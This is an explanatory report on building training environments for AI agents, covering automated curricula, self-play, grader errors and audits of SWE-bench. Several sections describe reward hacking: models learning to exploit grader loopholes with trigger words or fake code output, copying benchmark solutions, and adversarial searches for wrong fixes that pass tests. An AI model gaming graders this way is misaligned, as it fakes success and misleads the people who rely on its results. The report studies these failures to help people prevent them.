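Another option is to accept the errors and use simulation only for early training. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents that moved from the simulator to the real software needed one-sixteenth as many real steps as agents that trained only in the software. Across WebShop and ALFWorld, with two training algorithms and three models, they scored higher in nine of twelve comparisons. The last 5,000 steps, taken in the real software, could correct some of the errors the agents had learned from the simulator. But developers still have to build a working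 environment for this final stage, even though they run it less.

Simulating an application also saves less than it used to, because models can now write the real one cheaply. A finished program costs very little to run, while a simulator needs a language model for every reply. *PhGPO* (2026), a study of planning with tools, used a model with 235 billion parameters. Smaller models are cheaper, and *CM2* mentions one with 1.5 billion parameters that imitates more than 20,000 tools. For a shop with orders and refunds, though, code is now cheap and more reliable than a simulator. Simulation makes more sense where nobody can write down the rules, as with a customer's side of a conversation, or where a tool's answers depend on private data that a builder can't copy.

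## Can an automated system choose tasks that keep an agent learning?

Training environments are of little use if their tasks are too easy or too hard for the model. A model learns nothing from a task when all its attempts get the same score. The right difficulty changes as the model improves, so a person or a program has to keep choosing new tasks.

Builders have rough rules for this. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. The two rules amount to much the same thing. If an agent passes a task with probability p, and its n attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

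1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Pass rate | At least one success in 8 attempts | In 64 | In 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 15% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% | 99.9% |

One success in 64 attempts is enough to learn from. The success gets an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure gets about −0.13, so training pushes the model strongly toward whatever that one attempt did. This is efficient if the attempt was sound, but harmful if it was a lucky guess or a trick that got past the grader.

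The column for eight attempts shows a problem for automation, because automated systems often judge a task's difficulty from about that many. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), for example, describes a system that drops any task the model solves in all eight attempts or in none. A task with a 2% pass rate has an 85% chance of being dropped because the model fails every attempt, although many builders want tasks this hard. Running more attempts would keep more of these tasks but use more computing power.

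Builders also care about the mix of task difficulties. One suggestion was to include tasks with pass rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because training on the easier ones can make the 0% tasks learnable, and to drop a task once its pass rate reaches about 70%. A set of tasks chosen and ordered this way is called a curriculum.

### Mazes and obstacle courses

Researchers were automating curricula before language models became agents, mostly for small networks that steer simulated robots or find their way through mazes. They call the field unsupervised environment design. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes its basic setup as a game between a student, which learns to act, and a teacher, which generates levels for the student to practice on. A teacher with no preference among levels just generates them at random. A common alternative is to look for levels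 where the student's regret is high:

regret = best achievable return − learner's return

Regret is the difference between the best achievable return (the total reward from one attempt) and the learner's return. If a perfect player would score 0.9 in a maze and the learner scores 0.2, the regret is 0.7, so there is a lot left to learn. In a maze with no exit, the regret is 0 because both would score 0. It is also 0 in a maze the learner has mastered. A teacher that looks for high regret therefore avoids both impossible and mastered mazes, while one that only looked for low scores could still choose impossible ones.

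POET, from 2019, evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, describing each course with a few numbers, such as the width of the gaps. It made new courses by randomly changing old ones and, instead of using regret, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers. Each course had its own walker, but POET also tried walkers on each other's courses and replaced a course's walker when another did better on it. Some walkers learned to cross courses that walkers trained from scratch on those courses could not.

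PAIRED, from 2020, also trained the teacher, a network that designed mazes for two learners to attempt. The teacher's reward was the second learner's return minus the first's. This difference approximates regret without requiring a perfect player for comparison. The teacher received no reward for a maze that neither learner could solve. The first learner became better at mazes it had never seen.

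ACCEL (2022) returned to evolution but used regret to guide it. It started with simple levels, made small edits to those with high estimated regret, and kept the edited versions that also had high estimated regret. The levels gradually became complicated without a trained designer, and learners did better in unfamiliar mazes than PAIRED's had.

Measuring regret exactly requires knowing how well the best possible player would score, which nobody knows in a complicated environment. A system might instead use the learner's best score so far, but that is a poor guide to regret on a level the learner has never solved. *Dreaming in Code* uses a simpler measure called learnability, which favors levels that the learner solves some of the time but hasn't mastered. This is close to the builders' rule about pass rates.

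Even a teacher that measures regret exactly can choose the wrong tasks. For example, a maze might have two identical doors, with the exit placed behind one of them at random. A player that knew the right door would always succeed, but the learner can only guess, so its regret stays at half the reward however long it trains. A teacher that maximizes regret could keep generating this maze instead of others where the learner could improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman et al., 2024) proposes a method that keeps the learner's worst-case regret as low as possible while continuing to train it on levels where it can still improve.

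People also had to define which levels were possible. A program that can only move walls can produce new mazes, but no other kind of task. In robotics, designing environments by hand is still a large part of the job. *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, a 2024 position paper by Park, Margolis and Agrawal, argues that most practitioners get a robot to learn by adjusting its environment, not the learning algorithm. They might redesign the reward, limit the robot's movements, or start it on flat ground before introducing stairs.

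OMNI-EPIC, also from 2024, went further by having a language model write environments as code. According to *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another model then judges whether each new task is interesting enough to keep. Using code allows a much wider range of environments, and the judge helps keep out pointless ones. But the judge doesn't learn during the process, so any mistakes it makes about what is interesting will persist.

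### Language models that set their own problems

In 2025, several groups applied similar ideas to language models. They used what they call self-play, in which a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them, and training improves both. In Absolute Zero, one model plays both roles. It writes short computer programs and has to work out, for example, what a program will print. Running the program gives the right answer, so no person has to supply it. R-Zero uses two copies of a model for mathematics. According to *Learning What to Practice* (2026), the copy that writes the questions gets more reward when the other is uncertain of the answer, and loses reward for repeating itself.

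Neither system needs a stock of tasks written by people, and neither is limited to one kind of maze. But a proposer that is rewarded for difficulty can find bad ways to produce it. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which p is the solver's success rate:

proposer's reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|

The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. It can earn this reward by writing a clear problem of medium difficulty, or one so vague that the solver guesses right half the time. *Skill Self-Play* reports that proposers trained only on this reward often drift toward badly posed or unsolvable tasks. Its solution is to reward the proposer only for tasks that pass a separate quality check.

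In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a check matters. They trained a model much as in Absolute Zero, with a solver that had to predict the output of programs. In some runs, a program entered the training pool only if it ran successfully and printed the same thing twice. In others, any program the system could read entered the pool. The untrained model predicted about 14% of outputs correctly. Accuracy rose to between 67% and 71% with the check, but without it fell below 1% under all four combinations of rewards.

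Two things went wrong without the check. In some runs, the solver's reward depended on how many of its 16 answers agreed with each other. Within about 200 steps, it learned to give the same wrong answer every time and earned nearly the full reward. In the other runs, the solver was scored against the actual output. The proposer filled the pool with programs whose output depended on chance details, such as the order in which Python lists the items in a set, so the correct answer became largely arbitrary. When Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny language that always gives one clear answer, solvers scored against the actual output no longer collapsed, but they barely improved without the check.

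The check also has to be strict. When 5% of the programs that should have failed the check passed it, the gap between agreement and correctness in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Scores on separate test problems held up until a much larger share of these programs passed, so a person watching only those scores would have noticed the problem late.

Checking that a program runs is easy, but a valid problem can still be a waste of time. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, found this in a long experiment on mathematical proofs written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They started with 3,323 theorems. For each theorem the solver hadn't yet proved, a second copy of the model wrote a simpler, related one to practice on. A third copy, the guide, scored the new theorem for relevance and clarity. The reward for writing a theorem was

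reward = difficulty score × guide's score

The difficulty score was 0 if the solver never proved the theorem in eight attempts, or if the theorem was among the easiest 30% of the batch. Otherwise it was 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded, so a theorem proved in two of eight attempts scored 0.75.

Without the guide, the practice theorems became long and convoluted. More than 80% had conclusions of the form "this or that or the other", which made them harder without making them useful. With the guide, the share stayed close to that in the original theorems. The proposer also had to keep learning. When Bailey and colleagues stopped training it, the solver soon exhausted the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote.

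The full system passed the projected ceiling of ordinary reinforcement learning in fewer than 80 rounds. After 200 rounds, its 7-billion-parameter model had proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the smaller model, which had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes. The results still show that self-play can keep producing useful practice for much longer than earlier experiments suggested.

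People still chose the target theorems. They also tuned the guide's instructions by running a long trial, reading the theorems it produced, and telling the guide to penalize the faults they saw. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces that judgment with a calculation of how training on a proposed task would change the solver's weights. It rewards the proposer if the change would also help on a chosen set of target problems. A person would still have to pick the targets, but wouldn't have to describe what a good practice problem looks like.

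### From problems to whole environments

A theorem or a short program is a single question. SPADE, the system that Liu, Yu and colleagues built, has one model write complete environments, including games with many turns and sets of tools, and then learn to act in them. In its role as designer, the model reads documents from a large collection of text, along with a record of environments it has already made. It writes a new environment in Python and, separately, a hint, such as a partial solution. The agent then attempts the environment with and without the hint, and the designer's reward is

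estimated regret = return with the hint − return without it

Suppose the agent wins a game in six of eight attempts with the hint and two of eight without it. The estimated regret is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The hint doesn't help if the game is impossible and isn't needed if the game is trivial, so the designer gets no reward in either case. PAIRED uses the same idea, but it compares the agent with a second learner instead of with the same model given extra information.

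Liu, Yu and colleagues compared SPADE with training on fixed collections of environments. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than with the best fixed collection on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. In a separate run on tool use, SPADE raised scores by 5.7 points on BFCL's multi-turn tasks and by 13.9 on ACEBench-Agent, another test of agents. Both the documents and the record of earlier environments were critical. Without outside material, a model can't easily set challenges that go beyond what it already knows.

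SPADE removes the earlier restriction to a human-designed space of levels, because the model can write any environment that fits in a program. But it still has the problem of the maze with two doors. For example, a game that asks for a random password revealed only in the hint would have the highest possible regret and teach the agent nothing. A quality check could catch such a crude case, but subtler versions, where the hint supplies a fact the agent had no fair way to discover, would be harder to spot.

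*Explorer-Zero* (2026) deals with impossible tasks more directly. Its proposer first acts in the environment, then describes what it did as a task. The solver has to match the state the proposer reached, so at least one route to the goal must exist. The proposer earns more reward for exploring further and combining more steps as the solver improves.

### A model that adjusts its own settings

When a training run stalls, engineers often read through the failures, guess what the model needs and change the mix of tasks by hand. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave this job to the model being trained. Their environment is a puzzle in which several players have to cross a grid with holes in it without colliding, sometimes by waiting for each other. The model, Qwen3-4B, plans every player's moves. A program generates the puzzles, and its settings control how many puzzles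 have each of eight grid sizes and, for each size, how many squares are holes and how many puzzles require a player to wait.

The first round of 4,000 puzzles used random settings. After each round, the model received a breakdown of its failures by type and grid size, its previous settings and results, and some general advice from the researchers. It then chose the settings for the next round. All the training puzzles had two players, and the final test puzzles had three to five. The table shows the share of test puzzles for which the model found valid paths.

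| Players | Before training | Settings fixed at random | Settings chosen by the untrained model | Settings chosen by the model in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14.8% | 40.4% | 45.2% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 3.4% | 26.7% | 27.6% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 15.1% | 16.0% | 18.7% |

Training apparently made the model better at choosing its own practice. The untrained model assigned all of the next round's puzzles to the four smallest grid sizes. The model in training kept all eight sizes but gave the largest only 5% of the puzzles, and later 3%, because it was no longer learning much from its failures there. It then moved some practice to 7×7 grids, which were near the limit of its ability.

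The gains depended heavily on what the model read before choosing. When Chen, Li and colleagues added details of the training algorithm to the prompt, the score with three players fell from 51.7% to 38.8%, which was worse than with random settings. In another version, the model wrote a summary of its reasoning after each round, then followed that summary even when new failures contradicted it. The researchers picked the best of six prompts by comparing scores on the final test, so the winning score is probably somewhat too high.

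The paper also presents its small model as a better environment designer than much larger commercial models. The scores for GPT-5.4 and the others appear to measure how well those models solve the puzzles rather than how well they design environments, so this claim is still untested. A comparison with settings chosen by an experienced engineer would be more informative than the paper's comparison with random settings.

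This system automates only the last of the six jobs in building an environment, setting the difficulty. Every puzzle comes from a generator that people wrote, so the model can't drift into producing nonsense, as a model that proposes tasks freely can. But it also can't invent a new kind of obstacle. It can adjust only 24 numbers, which gives it about as much freedom as the teachers had in the older maze experiments.

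### Making old tasks hard again

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, mostly at Google, 2026) gives the model more freedom but keeps the goals fixed. It adds a layer of code between an existing environment and the agent. The layer can change where a task begins, block certain actions, or hide part of what the agent sees, but the original grader still determines whether the agent succeeded. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the layer might shut the mug in a drawer so the agent has to search for it.

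A designer, which is the same model as the agent, chooses the changes for each task:

1. It reads five attempts at the original task.
2. It diagnoses a weakness, such as submitting a bug fix without running the tests.
3. It writes code that makes the weakness matter, for example by rejecting any fix the agent hasn't tested. If the agent is struggling, it makes the task easier instead.
4. It runs the agent five more times and then accepts, rejects or revises the change, with up to five rounds of revision.

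The designer is good at adjusting difficulty. In ALFWorld, a text-based household environment, the agent either always passed or always failed most tasks, and only 6 of 100 tasks had a success rate between 40% and 60%. When Huang and colleagues asked for that range, the designer brought 80% of the tasks into it.

In the main experiments, the agent's practice attempts became short written lessons, such as "run the relevant tests before and after a change", which it could look up during later tasks. The practice didn't change the model's weights. The table gives average success rates on unmodified tasks that weren't used for practice.

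| Benchmark | No lessons | Lessons from the original environments | Lessons from the altered environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 61.7% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| WebArena (websites) | 38.7% | 38.5% | 41.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 47.7% | 49.9% | 52.6% |
| OfficeQA (office documents) | 54.2% | 54.4% | 56.2% |
| SpreadsheetBench | 46.4% | 45.9% | 49.2% |

The altered environments gave the best results on all five, although the advantage on bug fixes was only about as large as the variation between runs. They also gave modest gains in reinforcement learning, which was tested on two benchmarks with a smaller model. Average success in ALFWorld rose from 85.5% with the original environments to 88.4% with the altered ones, though it fell slightly on the less familiar half of the household tasks. Success at online shopping rose from 66.0% to 67.4%.

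EnvHarness comes closer than the other systems here to what full automation would require. It finds a weakness in the agent without being told what it is, creates practice for it, and checks that the practice is neither trivial nor impossible. It tries each change on the agent, so it doesn't need to estimate regret from a formula. But it works from tasks and graders that people have already made. If those cover only bug fixing, it can find a better way to teach bug fixing without discovering that the agent also needs to learn about tax law.

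Some of the obstacles it invents are odd. One disabled the usual command for running tests, so the agent learned to get around the missing command. Another treated any test run that didn't name a file as a timeout. Learning to work around these obstacles may help when a real computer is badly set up, but that is a small part of programming. A designer that looks mainly at success rates can't distinguish a valuable difficulty from an arbitrary one. The maze designers had the same problem with uninteresting levels.

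### When the loop runs down

Most of these experiments are short, and they slow down for different reasons.

| System | Older limit it removes | Older limit it keeps | Length of reported run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | The guide filters out pointless problems | People choose the targets and tune the guide | 200 rounds |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | People no longer define the space of environments | Regret is an estimate, and now depends on a hint | At least 384 training steps |
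| Chen, Li and colleagues | Nobody has to reset the difficulty by hand | People write the generator and its settings | 3 rounds |
| Huang and colleagues | The designer can invent obstacles in code | People supply the tasks and graders | 300 environments |

Three rounds are too few to tell whether the puzzle-solving model would have kept improving. EnvHarness ran long enough to show some slowing. Success on SWE-bench Verified reached 54.8% after 300 altered environments, compared with 52.1% after the same number of originals. It was still rising, but each round added less than the one before. By the third round, the agent solved about a third of the practice tasks on every attempt. The designer tried to make these tasks harder, but its changes either had no effect or made them impossible, so the agent could learn nothing more from them.

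A free proposer doesn't run out of tasks in that way, but Pu and colleagues found that even their stable runs reached a ceiling because the proposer could produce only a limited number of new problems. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the way a model samples tasks. It tends to produce clean, familiar tasks that resemble its training text, and too few of the rare kinds that demand more thought. Using outside documents helps, as it did for SPADE, and so does penalizing repetition, but neither guarantees that the new tasks will cover the skills an agent lacks.

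The longest run, by Bailey and colleagues, had the clearest targets. Its proposer always had a particular unproved theorem to work toward, and a computer could check with certainty whether a proof was right. Their records show that the curriculum worked as intended, with more of the practice theorems written for a difficult theorem being at a useful level as the solver came closer to proving it.

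In much office and professional work, a system can't calculate a pass rate. Without a reliable way to distinguish good legal memos from bad ones, for example, it can't determine whether memo-writing tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* warns that tasks in such fields may swing between trivial and hopelessly hard. All the methods here adjust difficulty by counting successes, so the grader's accuracy limits how well they work.

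## Can AI write graders that reward only real success?

A grader can accept a wrong solution (a false positive), as when a coding task's tests pass a bug fix that doesn't fix the bug. It can also reject a correct one (a false negative), as when one of Mechanize's graders looked for an agent's work in the wrong copy of a repository. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the rates of these two errors separately, because a lenient grader affects a model's training differently from a strict one.

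### A third of the rewards

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 attempts at a hard task and truly succeeds in 2% of them. The grader accepts 95% of the true solutions and wrongly accepts 1% of the failures:

true solutions rewarded = 200 × 0.95 = 190

false solutions rewarded = 9,800 × 0.01 = 98

share of rewards going to false solutions = 98 ÷ (190 + 98) ≈ 34%

This grader is right about 98.9% of the attempts, but a third of its rewards are undeserved because failures so heavily outnumber successes. The same grader does much better on easy tasks:

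| Attempts that truly succeed | Rewards that go to false solutions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 2% | 34% |
| 0.5% | 68% |
| 0% | 100% |

Builders want tasks near the bottom of this table, since models have the most left to learn from them. The last row is a particular problem for automated curricula. If a task is impossible, this grader still accepts 1% of attempts, so a system that requires at least one success in 64 rollouts would keep the task nearly half the time.

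### Why training can make it worse

The training algorithm gives an accepted attempt the same advantage whether it was right or wrong. The effect of wrongly accepted attempts on the model depends on whether they have anything in common.

If the errors are random, they push the model in many unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while true solutions still earn rewards far more often than false ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) sums up this case in one number:

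J = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate

When J is above zero, the model learns, though more slowly than with a perfect grader. At zero it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. The grader in the example has a J of 0.94, which is excellent.

Experiments with random errors mostly agree. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. In one, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a Qwen model still rose from 5% to 72% on a math benchmark, compared with 76% when the rewards were correct. In the same study, a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

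Real graders tend to make the same mistake repeatedly, and a model can learn to trigger it. On the example task, an honest attempt earns a reward about 3% of the time, while an attempt that uses a reliable trick earns one every time. Training therefore makes the trick more common, and the more the model uses it, the more training reinforces it. This feedback loop entrenches reward hacking, and it is strongest on hard tasks, where honest attempts rarely earn a reward.

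Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted such mistakes in a grader for arithmetic problems. In one run, the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word and still did the sums, but once nearly every attempt passed, it had little left to learn from. Its true success rate stalled at 64%, compared with 86% with a correct grader. In another run, the grader accepted any answer containing "python". The model began writing text that looked like code, followed by a made-up result, and its true success rate fell below 1%. Such a collapse could happen even when the grader made very few mistakes at the start. Consistent false rejections mostly just delayed learning, because the model found ways to avoid them.

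False rejections are also easier to correct. Cai and colleagues have a second model review some of the rejected answers to estimate how many were right, then adjust training to account for the error. Gupta and Joshi found no tests of this kind of correction on grading mistakes that a model can exploit.

The best evidence that weak graders do little harm is Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang trained small coding models on 250 Python exercises, using either the original tests (about three per exercise) or a stricter set (about 105). The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, and 48% of the programs they wrongly accepted had real bugs. But after 400 training steps, models trained with the original tests and those trained with the stricter set differed by only 0.20 points on new exercises. Zhang registered the main analysis in advance, and two other model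 families gave similar results.

These findings are compatible because one trick worked on every problem in the arithmetic experiment, while each exercise in Zhang's had its own gap. Zhang's models therefore had no general trick to learn, and wrongly accepted programs didn't become more common during training. Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may also be too weak to find the tricks that larger models find. People who build environments for the leading developers told Barber and Denain that robustness to reward hacking was their most important measure of quality.

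Automation probably makes grading errors more dangerous, because a pipeline that has one model write thousands of graders from the same instructions is likely to repeat its mistakes. The shared faults that Jiang and colleagues repaired mostly made tasks unsolvable, which wastes effort but doesn't teach the agent bad behavior. If a shared fault made graders accept bad work, the agent could use the same trick on hundreds of tasks.

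Greenblatt was unsure how much harm many flawed environments would do. On this evidence, training can tolerate many scattered errors but far fewer shared loopholes. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no study that tested how grader errors affect agents trained on long tasks.

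### Is checking easier than solving?

The optimistic argument is that many problems are much easier to check than to solve. A proof can take years to find, but if it is written in Lean, a computer can check it in moments. If most useful work were like this, a model could write sound graders for tasks it can't yet do, and training on those tasks could produce a better model than the one that wrote the graders.

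The argument is strongest when success produces an exact result that a short program can check, such as a valid proof, a number or a changed database record.

Somebody still has to specify the right thing to check. Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of Lean problems that reported 4,833 faults, including statements that were trivially true and statements that could not be proved. Checking for exact answers is also difficult, because the same number can be written as "1/2" or "0.5". In another audit they cite, four configurations of widely used math graders accepted from 54% to 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference.

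Writing a grader is also harder than the argument implies. Someone checking a single bug fix only has to read that fix, but a test suite has to reject every wrong fix an agent might submit and accept every right one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) cites a study in which only 9% of model-written test suites both accepted correct fixes and rejected incorrect ones. Browser Use partly avoids this problem by writing each rubric after an agent has read eighteen attempts, but as training continues, the agent being trained may start doing things that none of those attempts included.

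Where no exact trace exists, builders usually have a language model judge the work, often against a rubric. Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for several graders:

| Grader | False solutions or points accepted | True solutions or points rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, math answers | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model, math answers | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak model with a rubric, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% |
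| Weak model with a rubric, science | 19.8% | 4.4% |

The rules reject too many correct solutions, and the models accept too many false ones. On a task where 2% of attempts succeed, a judge with the error rates in the second row would give about 95% of its rewards to false solutions. Stronger judges do better, but they can only apply the rubric they are given, and in the medical study that rubric rewarded the wrong things. Models trained with a strong judge satisfied more of its criteria, yet judges comparing the answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78% of prompts.

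Software tests similarly miss design quality, as a researcher at one of the newer developers told Barber and Denain. Verification also gets worse as code gets longer. Zhang cites a study of long coding tasks in which the gap in verification widened by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size.

The advantage of checking over solving may also shrink as training succeeds, because a strong model's mistakes look more like correct work. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a judge with no reference answer caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

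### What the SWE-bench audits found

People write bad graders too, even for task sets that many experts have reviewed. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, three working independently on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of those 500 tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a specific implementation detail, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

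The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model struggled with. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the full set, and the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. Because the audit selected tasks that looked hard, it was more likely to include tasks with overly strict tests than tasks with overly lenient ones, which look solved.

OpenAI then recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks are broken. This time, an automated filter selected the tasks to review. It read the instructions, tests and model attempts for all 731 and flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks (27% of the 731) to be broken. Separately, five engineers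 examined each flagged task, and their review found 249 (34%) broken. The 445 tasks that the filter passed got no deeper review, so the real figure could be higher.

The agents found most of the problems the engineers found, but did worst at spotting tests too weak to catch incomplete work. Weak tests were the engineers' most common complaint on 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Such tests accept false solutions, so AI review was least reliable on the errors that do the most damage in training.

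Models can also pass by finding an answer instead of working one out. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

The benchmark's maintainers have since repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, which took 404 hours of engineers' time. Rajan had a model try to pass 100 tasks from the repaired version with wrong solutions, and it still succeeded on 23.

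Many training environments are built from the same kind of bug fixes and tests, so they have similar faults. Rajan also examined attempts from SWE-smith that had passed their tests and become training data for a coding model. Of the 873 attempts whose fixes differed from the known one, reviewers judged 6.9% wrong, and a stricter review would have put the figure at about 10%. The reviewers were all models, and they looked at only 12 of the 123 code repositories.

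The developer of the model Avalon-M1 checked its environments before training but still had to correct many of them afterwards. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environments during a single run, though some may have addressed faults other than bad graders. Several well-known public collections, including SWE-rebench V2, had exposed the answer or information about the hidden tests. Catching such faults early also matters because cheating learned in coding environments can spread into wider misbehavior.

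### Testing the tests

The usual first check is whether the grader accepts a known solution and rejects the untouched starting state, and it filters out many bad graders. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to close loopholes in SWE-bench tasks, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the known correct fix. A pipeline can discard these tests automatically, with almost no extra effort.

The surviving tests still had to reject the wrong solution they were written to catch. A second model judged whether they did. Running the code showed that 30 of the 61 approvals that could be checked were wrong. Among tests that the known fix had already passed, 16 of 42 approvals (38%) were wrong. The judge marked seven vulnerable tasks as repaired, but only one was.

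Asking a model to review an environment without running a full attempt has similar limits. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that an agent could complete only 48.6% of the tasks in a set of model-generated websites. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed broken workflows, and a single review by a language model also left many tasks blocked.

A more demanding check has a model look for wrong solutions that the grader accepts. In Rajan's main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 found such solutions for 22% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them for 58%, averaged over three runs. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because the attacker could see the tests and part of the known fix, and many of its solutions failed only in cases the bug report didn't mention. Counting only failures in cases the bug report described, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded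 on 22% of tasks.

A grader that withstands one attacker may therefore fail against the next, and the agent in training is also improving, so builders would have to repeat the attacks with each new generation of models. The attacks also need checking, because when Sonnet 5.5 couldn't see the known fix, 31% of the supposedly wrong solutions that passed the tests were in fact the known fix.

Repairing a grader after each successful attack helps. Rajan cites a project that did this on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and cut Claude Opus 5's attack success rate from 70% to 12%. Model judges also improve, but less reliably. In an experiment reviewed by Gupta and Joshi, researchers trained judges on the phrases that had fooled them, and false acceptances during later training fell from an average of 655 to 42. Another search then found new phrases that fooled the improved judges between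 9% and 31% of the time.

### When the checkers share a blind spot

The last common check is to require several models to agree. If nine judges were each wrong 20% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong only about 2% of the time. If they all made the same mistakes, the majority would still be wrong 20% of the time. Real judges share more mistakes than builders might hope. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models were worth about two independent votes, and that cleverer ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of what was lost.

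The problem is worse when one model writes the task, the known solution and the grader, because a single misunderstanding can affect all three. This happened in many of LegoEnv's faulty tasks.

It is less clear that models are especially bad at spotting their own mistakes. Zhang asked two leading models to assess incorrect programs they had written that weak tests had accepted, and the models did poorly. A follow-up designed to isolate the effect of authorship was inconclusive, and earlier studies that Zhang cites disagree. Grading with a model from another family is a sensible precaution, but the nine-judge result suggests that it removes only some of the shared errors.

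Running each test against a fix known to be right works better, because the result doesn't depend on a model's opinion. Rajan's repair process did this for 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data, and for 290 of them it produced a test that the known fix passes and the wrong fix fails. The known fix was available because SWE-smith starts with working software and breaks it. Invented business tasks and legal memos have no such independent answer.

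A developer can't solve this by watching the scores more closely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show mathematically that developers generally can't use the information available during training to detect these errors, or to guarantee reducing them without also losing correct solutions. They propose auditing some attempts separately for correctness and using the results to adjust training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correct solutions.

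The amount of auditing could still be large. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty grader with a perfect one at regular intervals. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, when they did this on every tenth training step, learning that would have plateaued was only delayed, but preventing a collapse took a perfect grader on every second step. That is practical for arithmetic, but for legal work it could mean having lawyers review half of what the agent produces.

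Huang and colleagues kept the human-built graders because, they argue, no amount of filtering can fully guarantee that model-written ones are reliable. But one of their five benchmarks is SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in at least 82 tasks. AI can take over this job without writing perfect graders if it matches people, who make many mistakes themselves, and avoids repeating one exploitable mistake across thousands of tasks.

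## Do AI-built tasks teach what real work requires?

A grader can score every attempt correctly on a task that nobody would ever ask for. Builders talk about the "quality" of an environment, but the word covers three separate questions:

- Does the software behave like the real system?
- Would people ask for this task, and in these words?
- Does the whole set of tasks cover the job?

A collection can do well on two of these and badly on the third. Browser Use's tasks come from real users and run on live websites, but the company drops any that involve submitting a form or buying something, so an agent could work through the whole collection without learning to place an order.

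### The right calendar, the wrong request

Turing's *Evaluating Tool-Using Agents in Production-Oriented Environments with OpenEnv* (2026) describes realistic software in which tasks can still be unrealistic. Its Calendar Gym copies the programming interface of Google Calendar, with more than 25 operations and rules about who may see or change each calendar. In one scenario, the agent must give Alice access to Bob's project calendar. Agents succeeded 89% of the time when given the calendar's exact identifier, but only 41% when given an ordinary description. Some agents took the first calendar that looked right without checking. Others looked up the same thing repeatedly or made up an identifier.

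Few people know the identifiers of their own calendars, so the lower figure is closer to what a user would experience. An agent trained only on tasks that supply the identifiers would get no practice at finding the right calendar, which is evidently the harder part. Models that write tasks seem prone to giving away such details, because they can see the database as they write. To correct for this, *Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite each request to hide the tool names and the order of the steps.

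Turing sells environments, and it doesn't name the models it tested or give the number of attempts. It also tested agents rather than training them, so the result doesn't show how much practice with ordinary requests would help.

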